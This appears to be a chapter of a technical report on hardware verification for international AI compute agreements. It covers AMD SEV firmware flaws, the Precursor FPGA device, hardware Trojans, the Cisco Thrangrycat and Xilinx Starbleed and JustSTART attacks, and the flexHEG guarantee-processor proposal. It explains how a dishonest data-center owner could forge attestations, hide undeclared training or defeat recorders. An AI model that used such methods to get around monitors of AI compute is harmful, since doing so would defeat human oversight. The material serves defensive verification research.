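Even a diligent owner could not have fully fixed Mior in November. AMD listed new SEV firmware dated 12 August, but The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* reported on 13 November that server makers would not get the platform firmware until December. A verifier that required the complete fix in November would have had to refuse every affected server.

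Intel's customers had already faced a choice between security and keeping their own customers connected. *SGX.Fail*, a 2022 study of Intel's older enclaves, examined the blockchain Secret Network and PowerDVD, a program for playing copy-protected Blu-ray discs. Both relied on attestation to keep secrets from the owners of the machines. Vulnerable machines could keep their trusted status for months after a flaw became public, and the researchers extracted secrets that both products depended on. The researchers blamed long update timelines and a complicated manual process for forcing this choice on the vendors.

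Under an AI agreement, refusing servers with a published flaw could stop a lawful training run or leave the verifier unable to monitor it. A grace period avoids both problems but gives a dishonest prover time to use the flaw. Suppose a verifier gives owners 90 days after each disclosure. StackWarp's grace period would have run from 15 January to 15 April 2026. Fabricked's would have begun on 14 April, and BreakFAST's would have ended on 10 August. The verifier would have accepted servers with at least one published flaw for 207 consecutive days.

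The verifier could instead count the deadline for installing new firmware from the day AMD releases it, whether or not AMD has explained what it fixes. AMD had released the Zen 4 and Zen 5 fixes for Fabricked and BreakFAST by 15 December 2025, so a 90-day limit would have required provers to install them by 15 March 2026, before either vulnerability was disclosed. This rule seems better, provided that server makers can keep up with AMD's releases. Its drawback is that the prover would have to install firmware that few people outside AMD have examined.

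### Attacks on the security processor's ROM

Raising the minimum version works only if an update can repair the flaw and the keys for newer versions are still secret. Neither condition holds against fault attacks on AMD's security processor, which physically disturb the chip, for example through its power supply, to cause an error at a critical moment.

In 2021, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin used a voltage fault to make the security processor's ROM accept firmware that AMD hadn't signed. The attack worked on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3. In 2023, researchers from the same university used a related attack on Zen 2 and Zen 3 to extract secrets from the TPM that AMD implements in the security processor's firmware. The second attack required a few hours of physical access to the machine.

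In the simplified key scheme, an attacker who takes control at this stage can get the secret s and easily calculate the key for any version. The attacker can then produce a validly signed report that the chip runs the newest firmware, whatever it actually runs. AMD can't rewrite the ROM in existing chips, so a full repair requires new silicon, perhaps with circuits that detect voltage disturbances. In the meantime, the verifier can revoke chips known to be compromised or try to control who has physical access to the hardware.

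AMD has since published two notices on this kind of attack, both in August 2025. Their titles refer to physical attacks on the security processor's ROM and to voltage faults against SEV. AMD still treats physical attacks as outside the SEV-SNP threat model, as its response to TEE.fail showed.

In August 2026, AMD did more to address a different physical attack, which could let someone run their own code on the security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) again places the attack outside the threat model but provides firmware mitigations. For the EPYC 7003 series, the update didn't change the boot loader's version number, so a verifier has to check a separate "platform info" bit in the report to detect the fix.

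### Whoever holds the signing key

heise online's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability* describes the theory behind trusted execution environments as requiring users to trust only the processor's manufacturer, which builds the signature chain for attestation into its hardware and firmware. EntrySign showed how much depends on that trust. Anyone who could exploit it gained, for microcode, a power that AMD had meant to keep for itself.

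Even after the repair, AMD could sign microcode that copies data out of protected virtual machines, or security processor firmware that reports a false measurement. There is no evidence that AMD has done either. But a government with authority over AMD might try to compel it to do so, and someone who stole AMD's signing keys could sign such code without AMD's knowledge.

Version numbers don't protect against a dishonest signer. AMD could sign two different firmware files and give both the version number 29. A verifier that checks only whether the number is at least 29 would accept either one. Publishing the hash of every firmware release in a transparency log, as Apple does for its server software, would help only if the attestation report also contained a hash of the firmware the chip had loaded. Even then, the verifier would depend on the chip's permanent code to measure that firmware correctly.

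Requiring roots of trust from two vendors, as Apple does at Google, would help, but two rival states might still object if both vendors answered to the same government. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for verification features built into AI chips. They call for open-source designs for secure boot and confidential computing, and for a way to check a scan of a finished chip against its published design. Existing AI chips may need to be replaced if they are too insecure.

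## The Precursor computer: using an FPGA when the chip factory is not trusted

Publishing a chip's design, as Baker and colleagues recommend, lets outsiders look for flaws in it but doesn't let them check whether the factory followed it. Hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang described this problem in his blog post *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?* (2019) and proposed putting the processor on an FPGA instead. Precursor, the pocket-sized computer he announced in 2020, works this way.

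### Why an open design isn't enough

Huang had earlier built Novena, an open-source laptop, with Sean Cross. The press described it as a more trustworthy computer, but building it made Huang more aware of how little he could trust. Every modern computer he looked at ran several pieces of closed firmware before any of its owner's code.

Critics suggested that Huang design an open processor too. He had worked in the chip industry and had edited chips' masks, the stencils that factories use to print circuits, after the design was supposedly final. He also knew that a courier or warehouse worker could swap a good chip for a bad one, and that a customer could buy a device, tamper with it and return it for the shop to sell again. He concluded that open hardware is "precisely as trustworthy as closed hardware", and that he had no inherent reason to trust either.

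Hashing makes software easier to verify than hardware. Hardly any user has read the Linux kernel's more than 25 million lines of code, but experts review it, and everyone else can check its hash just before running it. No similar test exists for a finished chip. To compare a chip with its design, a laboratory strips it layer by layer and photographs each layer with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. Huang mentions an X-ray method that leaves the chip intact, but it needs a microscope the size of a building. He estimated that even a proof of concept for a non-destructive inspection system would cost tens of millions of dollars and take a couple of years.

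A buyer therefore cannot thoroughly inspect a modern chip and still use it. This also limits software checks, because a chip has to compute the hashes, and a malicious chip could run a bad program and report the hash of a good one.

### Choosing the circuit after the factory has finished

With an FPGA, the owner compiles a processor from source code into a bitstream and loads it after the chip has left the factory. A factory that wanted to add a hidden circuit to copy the processor's signing key would have to build that circuit before anyone had decided which part of the FPGA's grid would hold the key. Postponing that decision is a form of late binding.

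Huang makes the location harder to guess by adding a random seed to the source code, so that each build puts the logic in different places. Suppose the build software could put one bit of the key in any of 8,000 places, and the hidden circuit monitors one of them. If every place were equally likely, the circuit would monitor the right one in 1 build out of 8,000. If it needed two particular bits, it would succeed in about 1 build out of 64 million. The factory could add circuitry to monitor more places, but Huang expects that a backdoor broad enough to work on most layouts would enlarge the silicon so much that an X-ray would show it.

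The real odds are less favorable because build software keeps connected parts close together rather than scattering logic evenly. An attacker could compile the same source code a thousand times to learn which places are likely. Huang calls the method cheap but "not bulletproof".

The protection also depends on the owner making a new build. Precursor comes with a preloaded bitstream, according to Crowd Supply, the site that sells it. Owners who never replace that bitstream all have the same layout, which anyone can study by buying a Precursor. If the manufacturer keeps making the same FPGA, a factory could target that layout in later batches.

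In AI verification, random placement would complicate attestation because each seed produces a bitstream with a different hash, so recorders with different seeds couldn't share a reference value. The prover and verifier could choose a seed together after the chips arrive and each compile the bitstream separately. If the build is reproducible, their hashes will match. The seed has to be secret only from the factory, and only until the factory has made the chips.

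Late binding can protect a small recorder much better than it can protect the AI chips that the recorder monitors, because FPGAs are too large and use too much power to replace a data center's GPUs.

### How Precursor applies the idea

Precursor is a development kit for Betrusted, a project to build a device for private messages, login codes and digital currency. Betrusted has no web browser or app store, because Huang's first principle is that complexity makes hardware harder to verify. Precursor has two FPGAs, according to Hackaday's *Bunnie's Betrusted Makes First Appearance as Mobile, FPGA-Based SoC Development Kit* (2020). One of them, a Xilinx Spartan-7, contains the main processor.

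His second principle is to verify the whole device, since a trustworthy processor helps little if the keyboard records what the owner types. The owner can remove the keyboard and hold it up to a light to check that it contains only switches and wires. The transistors on the black-and-white screen are large enough to inspect with a cheap USB microscope. A color screen would have needed a controller chip with millions of transistors that the owner couldn't inspect.

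When Precursor starts, the FPGA decrypts the bitstream and configures itself as a processor, a small memory for keys, and circuits for hashing and public-key cryptography. The processor then checks the signature on the operating system's kernel. The source code for these parts is public, and a transcript at diyhpl.us of a talk on Precursor describes them.

The third principle is that owners should verify and seal the hardware themselves. In *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security* (2020), Huang explains that the device can generate its own encryption key and burn it permanently into the FPGA. The device encrypts the bitstream with this key, then burns a fuse that stops the FPGA from starting with any bitstream not encrypted with it. No factory or outside tool ever has the key. NVIDIA's GPUs, by contrast, get their signing keys at the factory. *Breaking the Trust Dependence on Third Party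 Processes for Reconfigurable Secure Hardware* (2019) proposes a similar arrangement, in which an FPGA starts empty and creates and maintains its own keys.

A key generated on the device is secret only if the random numbers used to make it are unpredictable. Precursor gets these numbers from electrical noise in a semiconductor and from a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates with slightly irregular timing. Huang published raw output from both sources for others to test. According to a later post on Bunnie Studios, early versions lacked two recommended features: continuous checks on the sources and processing to even out their output. Because the processor is on an FPGA, Huang could add the missing circuits without making a new chip.

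*What is a System-on-Chip (SoC)*, a 2020 post on the same blog, warns that the processor design "can and will change over time". A verifier would need a new review and a new reference value for every change to a recorder's circuit.

### Sealing the device

After inspecting the device and generating a key, the owner snaps a metal lid over the sensitive parts and drips clear epoxy through its holes. The owner then puts a piece of tissue paper with their drawing on it into the wet epoxy. Anyone who breaks the seal will have trouble replacing it with a convincing copy, because people easily recognize their own drawings. Precursor's makers don't apply the epoxy at the factory, since that would prevent the owner from looking inside. They can't repair or replace a device after the owner has tried to seal it.

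The seal is meant more to show tampering than to prevent it. Huang says that if a Precursor works and its seal is intact, probably nobody has tampered with it. But a well-prepared adversary who confiscates or steals one could extract its secrets in as little as a few hours. This FPGA family's bitstream encryption has a flaw, so in his assessment Precursor resists tampering only as well as the glue does.

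This is a reasonable level of protection for a device that someone carries in a pocket, but a recorder in a data center would spend years in the prover's building. Both sides could inspect it at the start and each put a drawing under the epoxy, and an inspector could later look for damage. Between visits, the prover could destroy the recorder to get its key and then sign false records with it. The verifier would discover this only at the next inspection, and would then have to distrust every record made since the previous inspection.

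### The parts that random placement doesn't protect

The FPGA's manufacturer knows where many important circuits are, including the configuration logic that loads the bitstream, because they are in the same place on every chip. The configuration logic handles the whole bitstream, so a backdoor there could search for a recognizable pattern, such as part of a well-known processor design, wherever the build software had put it.

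Huang chose the Spartan-7 partly because outside researchers had studied its family for years, down to individual logic gates in its key storage and encryption circuits. By 2020 they had reported no special access for law enforcement and no hidden key stores. Their findings are useful evidence about the design of the chips they studied, but not about every chip the factory has made since.

Transceivers are another weakness in an FPGA that records network traffic. These fixed circuits convert fast signals on a cable into data the FPGA's logic can process. Precursor's FPGA doesn't have high-speed transceivers, but a recorder in an AI data center might need them. A compromised transceiver could give the recording circuit an altered copy of the traffic, or send out data the circuit never receives.

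Random placement also does not protect against malicious build software. In 2019, Huang still needed the manufacturer's closed software to compile the processor. A malicious compiler could add a backdoor to the processor and connect it to the right wires whatever the seed. Two open-source projects were working on this problem. SymbiFlow was developing an open compiler, and Project X-Ray was documenting the bitstream format. Huang argued that even with incomplete documentation, a user could notice if a bitstream activated an unfamiliar feature of the chip.

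| Possible location of a backdoor | Does random placement help? | Another defense |
|---|---|---|
| A few of the grid's logic elements | yes | X-rays, if the added circuit is large |
| Configuration logic and key storage | no | outside study of the chip, and inspection of samples |
| Transceivers | no | a second recorder with a different make of chip |
| Build software | no | open tools and inspection of the bitstream |

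Using a second make of chip may be the most practical of these defenses. In a comment under Bunnie Studios' *Precursor*, Huang says that the processor's generic source code can be compiled for any FPGA, with some tuning. Two sides that distrust each other's suppliers could each provide an FPGA, load equivalent circuits and compare the hashes the chips produce from the same traffic. If only one chip had a backdoor that falsified the hashes, the results would differ. The comparison would not detect a chip that calculated every hash correctly but leaked the data.

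### Looking for changes made at the factory

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip. According to *A Real-World Hardware Trojan Detection Case Study*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, it may add or replace logic cells, and it may leak information or act as a kill switch. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the risk mainly in the early stages of design and manufacturing.

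Most companies that design chips no longer own advanced factories. They send a layout file to a separate manufacturer, as *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) explains. If the manufacturer alters the design, the change may do nothing until a particular condition triggers it, and a later software update can't necessarily correct it.

Testing a chip's behavior is therefore unlikely to find a carefully hidden Trojan. If the Trojan activates only when it receives a certain 64-bit number, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ numbers to try. Testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 580 years.

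Inspection under an electron microscope looks for the altered circuit directly, but the chips that pass are no longer usable. Inspectors have to examine a random sample and draw conclusions about the rest. If the factory altered a fraction f of a large batch, and inspectors examine n chips without missing anything, then

chance of finding at least one altered chip = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of finding an altered chip, inspectors have to destroy about 300 chips if 1% are altered, and about 3,000 if 0.1% are. The sample also has to be random, since a prover who can choose which chips go to the laboratory will send unaltered ones.

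Those numbers would be very hard to reach with current methods. According to *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026), stripping and photographing even one chip takes extensive time and resources. Software can help compare the images, but no single organization can easily collect enough of them to train it. The paper examines federated learning, in which each organization trains a model on its own images and shares only the model updates. These updates can reveal images, as Husain and Nguyen showed with photographs, so a chip company might still hesitate to take part.

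Split manufacturing, like using an FPGA, gives the factory less information about the circuit. One factory makes the transistors and another adds some of the wiring, so the first doesn't get the complete design. Researchers have defeated simple versions by inferring the missing connections, because design software arranges chips in predictable ways. Random placement on an FPGA may have a similar weakness if the attacker knows how the build software works.

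Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, survey the threats from design through manufacturing and the available countermeasures. They conclude that "no single technique provides sufficient protection" and recommend using several together, with stricter checks for chips where a successful attack would do the most harm. By that standard, a recorder's chip would deserve a stricter check than most. A data center would probably need far fewer recorders than GPUs, which makes it more realistic to destroy a sample of them for inspection.

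Ilhan works at the chip equipment maker ASML, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He and his colleagues also argue for neutral inspection authorities and ways to share manufacturing data without exposing trade secrets. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* is more optimistic and describes a verifiable supply chain as within reach, but it raises the question of why anyone should trust a third-party inspector. That question would be especially hard for two rival states to answer.

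### When the designer is the adversary

All these inspections compare the chip with its intended design, so they will not detect a backdoor that the designer put in the design and an honest factory reproduced. Cyberagentur's *OevIT Vorstudien Los 4 Lieferketten* (2026), a German study of supply chains, includes an attack model in which neither the design company nor the factory is trustworthy. This is the relevant model for a state that has to rely on a rival's AI chips.

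Publishing the design would let the other side search it for a backdoor, but the search would be hard because a modern AI chip has billions of transistors. Baker and colleagues say that even the narrower task of matching a scanned layout to its source code is an open research problem.

A dishonest designer could also weaken key generation. Suppose a chip seems to create its attestation key at random but actually picks it from a million keys that the designer can calculate. Each key would look random in statistical tests. The designer could try all million, find the one that matches the chip's public key, and forge the chip's attestations without physical access to it.

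The designer usually supplies the firmware and its reference values too, so firmware with a hidden function would still pass attestation.

A verifier who checks that the declared work accounts for all of a data center's computing relies even on the chips' stated speed. Suppose a designer helps a prover by understating a chip's speed, so that the chip is 25% faster than its specification. A job that should keep the data center busy for 100 days would take only 80, and the prover could use the other 20 for undeclared work. A power meter would show the chips working for all 100 days, as declared.

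The verifier could measure the speed itself, but a chip might run slowly until it received a secret command. Baker and colleagues consider separate monitoring devices the best way to make existing AI chips verifiable, because states could add the devices to insecure chips and design them primarily for security. Such a device still needs trustworthy hardware of its own. However, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for recording a data center's traffic in which the two sides don't have to trust the same processor.

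## Cisco's Trust Anchor and Xilinx's encrypted bitstreams: how FPGA anchors have failed

An FPGA offers some protection against an untrusted factory, but a recorder built on one is only as trustworthy as its bitstream. In Cisco's network equipment, the FPGA loaded its bitstream without checking who had written it. Xilinx, which then had about half of the FPGA market, built checks into its chips, but researchers bypassed them in one generation and found a different flaw in the next.

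### How an FPGA starts

Most FPGAs lose their configuration when the power goes off, so a block of fixed circuits called the configuration engine has to load the bitstream again at every start. Ender, Moradi and Paar (2020), in *The Unpatchable Silicon*, describe what happens on Xilinx's 7-series chips when the owner has switched on bitstream encryption:

1. The engine reads an unencrypted header, which tells it how to decrypt the rest.
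2. It decrypts the rest with a key stored inside the FPGA, carries out the commands it finds there, and sets the circuit's tables and switches.
3. It computes an authentication tag from the decrypted data and compares it with the tag in the file.
4. If the tags match, it starts the circuit. If they don't, it resets the chip.

The owner can burn the key permanently into fuses or keep it in a small battery-backed memory, which loses the key if someone cuts the power. Through a configuration port, often a standard debugging connection called JTAG, engineers can load a bitstream directly or read the current configuration back to check for mistakes. This readback would expose the decrypted design, so the engine blocks it once encryption is on.

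The configuration engine is the FPGA's root of trust. Nobody can reprogram it, and a circuit that loads later can't make up for a mistake in the engine.

### Attesting a circuit remotely

These checks let an FPGA reject the wrong bitstream, but they don't show a remote verifier which bitstream it accepted. FPGA makers assumed one trusted owner would load the keys in a secure place before sending the device out. The chips can hold a secret encryption key and the hash of a public key, but they have no private key for signing attestations.

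*ShEF* (Zhao, Gao and Kozyrakis, 2022) builds attestation on these features for people who rent FPGAs from cloud companies. It starts from the chip's own checks and loads a small program called the security kernel. The kernel loads the customer's circuit, attests to it for a remote verifier, and secures ports such as JTAG while the circuit runs. On Amazon's FPGA servers, all data going in or out passes through the shell, a set of Amazon-controlled circuits on the same chip. ShEF encrypts and authenticates this data, so the customer doesn't have to trust the shell or the server's CPU.

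Zhao and colleagues implemented the whole process on one FPGA and adapted the data protection to six circuits. On Amazon's servers, the overhead ranged from 0% to 122%, and the protection took up 3.1% to 11% of the chip's area. The range is wide because the circuits use memory differently.

Liao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SNO*, adapt the idea to network cards with an FPGA and a small processor on board. These cards handle data packets as they arrive, which is close to what a recorder of data center traffic would do. An SNO attestation works roughly as follows:

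- The card's vendor burns a secret key into the FPGA's fuses and supplies an encrypted startup image. The fused key unlocks only the first part of the image, and each later part has its own key.
- The image starts a program called the SNO Manager, which generates a fresh attestation key.
- The customer's software sends a challenge, and the manager replies with a signed hash of the startup image.
- If the hash is right, the two sides set up encrypted communication. The manager loads the customer's circuit, and further circuits encrypt and authenticate everything that passes between it and the shell.

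In tests with a prototype and simulations, SNO increased the delay of five network functions by 7.7% to 143.2%. The large percentages arise because the original delays were very short, and the added time was always under 96 nanoseconds. The protected manager also added 0.58 seconds to startup and 40 milliseconds to loading a circuit. These delays are unlikely to stop an inspector from using such a card.

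The assumptions about trust are a bigger obstacle. Both designs trust the hardware vendor, and neither tries to prevent covert channels or denial of service. Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker with full physical control of the FPGA after manufacture, which fits a prover fairly well. Liao and colleagues assume a cloud company that follows the agreed procedures but may try to read its customers' data. Such a company is much less hostile than a prover who wants to falsify a log. SNO's long-term signing key is also part of the startup image, so the vendor that prepares the image could keep a copy of the key, and anyone who decrypted the image would have it too.

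### Cisco's Trust Anchor: a bitstream without a check

In 2013, Cisco began selling equipment with its Trust Anchor module, which is supposed to stop a router, switch or firewall from running altered startup software. *Defeating Cisco Trust Anchor*, by Kataria, Housley and colleagues, examines the module in one router, the ASR 1001-X, where it is a Xilinx Spartan-6 FPGA. The FPGA checks the first programs the router's main processor runs and controls the processor's reset signal. If the check fails, the FPGA resets the processor after about 100 seconds. Kataria and colleagues count this delay as a flaw in itself, because the altered software runs until the reset.

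The FPGA's bitstream was stored unencrypted in a flash memory chip that the router's operating system could write to. Cisco's update program didn't check whether a new bitstream came from Cisco, and the FPGA had no way to authenticate what it loaded. The bitstream file contained checksums, but these only catch accidental damage, since anyone who changes the file can recalculate them.

Someone with administrator rights could therefore disable the Trust Anchor, and it stayed disabled after every restart. The researchers, from Red Balloon Security, called the flaw Thrangrycat (CVE-2019-1649). They had to change only 15 bytes, apart from the checksums. They didn't need to understand most of the circuit, because they only had to stop the FPGA from resetting the processor. An unpublished bitstream format gives little protection against someone who wants to switch off one function.

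Red Balloon Security's *Thrangrycat* (2019) points out that the altered bitstream could also block later updates. A fix sent through the normal update path would then not reach the compromised routers.

Cisco and Red Balloon described the danger differently. Cisco (2019) called it a local attack that required administrator rights, access to the operating system underneath Cisco's own software, and an exploit written for the particular device model. It knew of no malicious use. Red Balloon stressed that an attacker could gain the operating system access over a network by using another flaw, in the web interface of Cisco's router software. According to Tenable's *Thrangrycat*, that flaw let a remote attacker run commands with full privileges on affected devices. The disagreement matters to a company worried about intruders, but much less in AI verification, where the prover has administrator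 rights from the start.

#### A repair that could break the router

Red Balloon Security republished Cisco's list of more than 100 affected product families. Cisco released software fixes, but in most cases the owner had to reprogram a low-level component that the device needs to work. If this failed, the device could become unusable and need new hardware. Cisco disclosed the flaw on 13 May 2019. The last revision of its advisory, 191 days later, still listed some fixes as due in December 2019 or January 2020.

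Even a successful update fixes only part of the problem. Cisco attributed the flaw to an improper check in the code that manages updates, and that code can be fixed. But an FPGA that can't authenticate its bitstream will still accept a false one from anyone who finds another way to write to the flash memory. Kataria and colleagues conclude that a proper fix requires different hardware and note that such equipment can stay in service for 10 to 20 years.

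They also criticize Cisco's design for not attesting to the bitstream while the device is in service, which left a remote verifier with no way to check which circuit was running. For future designs, they recommend continuous attestation and a root of trust that nobody can change. They also suggest filling the unused parts of the FPGA with dummy logic, which leaves an attacker less room to add circuits.

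Kataria and colleagues argue that the Trust Anchor will probably remain flawed as long as Cisco tries to get an unchangeable root of trust from a reprogrammable chip. This seems too strong as a general rule. If the chip's fixed configuration engine accepts only bitstreams with a valid signature, the engine is the root of trust, and nobody can reprogram it. The argument then depends on whether the engine's checks work.

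### Starbleed: acting on data before checking it

Xilinx's 7-series chips did have such checks, but in 2020 Ender, Moradi and Paar published an attack, called Starbleed, that defeated them. It also works on the older Virtex-6 chips, although there it recovers only part of the bitstream.

The 7-series authentication tag is an HMAC, a code calculated from the data with a hash function and a secret key. In simplified form, the file is

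tag = HMAC(M, design)

file = E(K, M ‖ design ‖ tag)

where E is encryption, K is the key stored in the FPGA, and M is the key for the tag. The design has two faults.

The first is that the engine carries out commands from the encrypted part of the file before it compares the tags. This type of encryption hides the data, but someone without the key can still alter the file in ways that have a predictable effect after decryption. The researchers could therefore make the engine put decrypted data in a register that outsiders can read. The engine later found that the tag was wrong and reset the chip, but the register kept its contents. Blocking readback didn't help, because the block covered the configuration and not this register.

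The second fault is that M is stored in the file it protects. Anyone who decrypts the file gets M and can calculate a valid tag for a different design. A leak that should have compromised only secrecy therefore also broke the authentication, and the researchers could make the chip accept bitstreams they had written themselves.

Ender and colleagues decrypted the bitstream without extracting the key K, by making the FPGA decrypt it 32 bits at a time. A bitstream of about 54 million bits took 3 hours and 42 minutes, and they estimate about 10 hours for a larger chip in the same family. Earlier attacks on these chips measured power consumption or aimed light at the silicon, which required costly equipment and physical access. Their attack, Starbleed, required only the encrypted bitstream and access to a configuration port. In some products, a networked microcontroller controls that port, and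 the researchers' university, Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2020), warned that an attacker might not need physical access.

Manufacturers can manage keys much more easily if they put the same key in every unit of a product, but an attack on one unit can then compromise the others. A prover could buy a second recorder, attack it without time pressure, and use the result against the sealed one in its data center.

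The researchers reported the flaw to Xilinx on 24 September 2019. Xilinx confirmed it the next day and said no patch was possible without changing the silicon. The 7-series accounted for around 35% of the company's revenue, according to its 2018 annual report, and FPGAs can stay in use for decades.

#### Why comparing the chip with its specification would not have helped

The flaw was visible in Xilinx's published documentation. Formal verification, which mathematically proves that a design matches its specification, would have passed the chip because the specification contained the same mistake. Comparing scans of a finished chip with its published design, as Baker and colleagues propose for AI chips, would also miss a mistake in the design itself. *The Unpatchable Silicon* recommends stating the security requirement separately (for instance, that decrypted data can never reach a configuration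 register) and checking the design against that.

The researchers had only partial remedies for existing chips. One is to obfuscate the design so that a stolen copy is hard to understand. This would do little for a jointly built recorder, since both sides would already have read the design. The other is to have the circuit board monitor two FPGA pins that can change during an attack. The board could then cut power to the chip and to its battery-backed key.

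### The signature check on newer chips

Xilinx's next series, UltraScale and UltraScale+, use a different encryption scheme, and Ender, Moradi and Paar could not make the Starbleed attack work on them. Moradi told All About Circuits that the latest series were highly unlikely to have the vulnerability.

The newer chips can also check an RSA signature, a public-key signature like those in an attestation. This removes the second fault in the 7-series design. The chip stores only the hash of a public key, so an attacker who reads the whole bitstream still can't sign a new one.

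The signature check also had a flaw: an attacker could bypass RSA authentication on UltraScale and UltraScale+ chips (CVE-2023-20570). Ender, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *JustSTART*, found it by fuzzing the configuration engine, which means sending it large numbers of unusual inputs and watching for unexpected behavior. They also rediscovered Starbleed and found inputs that crashed the engine and left the whole FPGA unresponsive.

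This flaw is also permanent in the silicon, but unlike Starbleed, it has an effective countermeasure, because the owner can choose settings that prevent the attack. AMD, which had by then bought Xilinx, acknowledged the researchers' report in its *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024).

A verifier would therefore have to know both the model of each chip and how it is set up. Two recorders could run the same signed circuit on the same kind of FPGA, yet one might accept an unsigned replacement. ShEF has this problem too. It relies on the built-in protections of UltraScale+ and other chips, and it predates *JustSTART* by two years. Anyone who uses ShEF on UltraScale+ chips should first confirm that the protective settings are enabled.

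One way to limit the harm from such flaws is to make as much of the protection as possible replaceable. *The Unpatchable Silicon* describes a way to do this on the Zynq-7000, a Xilinx chip that combines an FPGA with processors. The fixed logic only checks the signature on a small first bitstream, which contains a decryption engine that then loads the real design. If someone finds a flaw in the decryption, the owner can replace the engine. The signature check cannot be replaced, so a flaw like the one *JustSTART* describes would defeat the arrangement.

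### What the flaws mean for Precursor and for network taps

Precursor's Spartan-7 belongs to the 7-series, so Starbleed applies to it. Huang wrote on Bunnie Studios that he had reproduced the attack and published the code. He also tried the two-pin remedy but found several easy ways around it, so he didn't rely on it.

An attacker using Starbleed needs access to the debugging port and the encrypted bitstream, so Precursor's epoxy seal covers both the port and the memory chip that stores the bitstream. Huang advises keeping even the encrypted file secret, which is one reason Precursor should still start only from bitstreams encrypted with its own key. Otherwise, an attacker with access to the port could load a bitstream designed to copy the memory chip's contents.

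The owner can erase a battery-backed key in a fraction of a second, and an attacker who cuts the device open may erase it by accident. But 7-series chips that start from a battery-backed key must also accept unencrypted bitstreams, which makes the encrypted file easier to copy. In a data center, the prover could also blame a lost key on a power failure. The inspectors would then have to give the recorder a new identity, and they might never learn what happened in between.

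Huang thinks the most reliable way into a sealed Precursor, a pocket computer, is to mill away the circuit board from behind, which destroys the device. He estimates that setting up a business to extract keys this way would cost a couple of hundred thousand dollars. That might deter a thief who wants the contents of one device, but it is trivial for a company that runs a large AI data center.

The Kintex UltraScale+ KU15P is a larger FPGA that appears in a proposal for network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a link. Starbleed does not affect UltraScale+ chips, but both the researchers and AMD say the RSA flaw affects the UltraScale and UltraScale+ series. Tap designers should therefore assume that the KU15P has the RSA flaw, apply the protective settings, and let the verifier check those settings before anyone seals the device.

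### What a bitstream anchor has to secure

The failures suggest five requirements for an FPGA that keeps records about a machine whose owner may want to falsify them.

| Part | How it failed | What a recorder needs |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Cisco's routers could overwrite their own Trust Anchor's bitstream | a memory chip that the monitored machine can't write to |
| Keys | 7-series bitstreams contained the key to their own authentication | a signature check, with the signing key kept outside the device |
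| Configuration port | Starbleed needed only the port and the encrypted file | a port that the owner can't reach without breaking a seal |
| Update path | Cisco's update program accepted any file | approval by both sides for every new bitstream |
| Readback | 7-series chips left decrypted data in a readable register | no route by which decrypted data or keys can leave the chip |

A prover with physical access can replace the memory chip, so protecting the storage isn't enough, and the FPGA itself has to reject a false bitstream. Encryption matters less here than it does for a company guarding a trade secret, because the prover and the verifier both know the design. But the key the recorder signs its log with has to stay secret, and the safest course is to leave it out of the bitstream.

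The recorder could instead derive its key from a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences between chips. The Zynq-7000 scheme gets its decryption key this way and has no stored key to steal. But the circuit that reads the PUF is in the first bitstream, which is not encrypted. An unauthorized bitstream running on the FPGA could read the PUF and send out the key, so the key's secrecy depends on the signature check to keep such bitstreams from running.

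Updates are the hardest of the five to settle. A prover that can install a new bitstream alone can install a dishonest one, but if nobody can install one, inspectors have to replace every device to fix a mistake in the recorder's circuit. The two sides could require both of their signatures on each update, but if the configuration engine checks only one signature, they would have to hold the signing key jointly or load updates together during an inspection. They would also need a way to reject old versions, as with AMD's firmware, because a bitstream with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

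An inspector will also want to confirm between visits that the approved circuit is still running. The circuit can't credibly report this itself, so the report must come from something that loaded earlier and the circuit can't alter, such as ShEF's security kernel. If the check that started the kernel has a flaw like the one described in *JustSTART*, the kernel's report may be false.

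## The flexHEG proposal: a monitoring processor sealed in with the AI chip

Several of the attacks described above required access to a memory bus, a configuration port or a chip's power supply. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) proposal would enclose these in a protective case, along with the AI chip and a small processor that monitors the chip's work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces the proposal and is the first of three reports for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. When the reports appeared in April 2025, the full system was only a design, and the one prototype they mention measures power use.

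The monitoring chip, called the guarantee processor, would ideally sit between the AI chip and everything else, where it could read the data and instructions passing in both directions. It would check a claim, such as that a training run stayed under a compute limit, and sign a certificate that gives the result without revealing the model's details. A secure enclosure would protect both chips and their memory. If someone broke in, the enclosure would erase the key that signs the certificates, and it could also permanently disable the AI chip. The guarantee processor could be used just to help owners prove claims, or it could also block work that breaks a rule.

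David Dalrymple, who developed the concept, originally wanted devices to enforce agreed rules entirely by themselves, so that no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. He and his co-authors now consider this probably infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip can't determine whether someone searching for flaws in software means to fix them or exploit them. Early enclosures would also need occasional inspections, and inspectors would need a list of the chips' owners and locations.

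### Where the guarantee processor sits

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favor a design they call an interlock, in which data and instructions can reach the AI chip only through the guarantee processor. An operator might feed false readings to a monitor attached to the side of a chip. An interlock is harder to deceive because the chip needs the same data that passes through the interlock to do its work.

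The interlock also encrypts what leaves the enclosure. Before a job starts, the guarantee processors involved exchange keys. This establishes which chips belong to the cluster and prevents other chips from reading the traffic. For speed, each chip uses one key for everything it sends. Anyone who breaks into one enclosure could therefore get the keys of every chip that sends data to it and forge messages from those chips.

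A manufacturer could build an interlock into the chip, or another company could add one later. A third option is to put the monitoring in new firmware, without adding any hardware.

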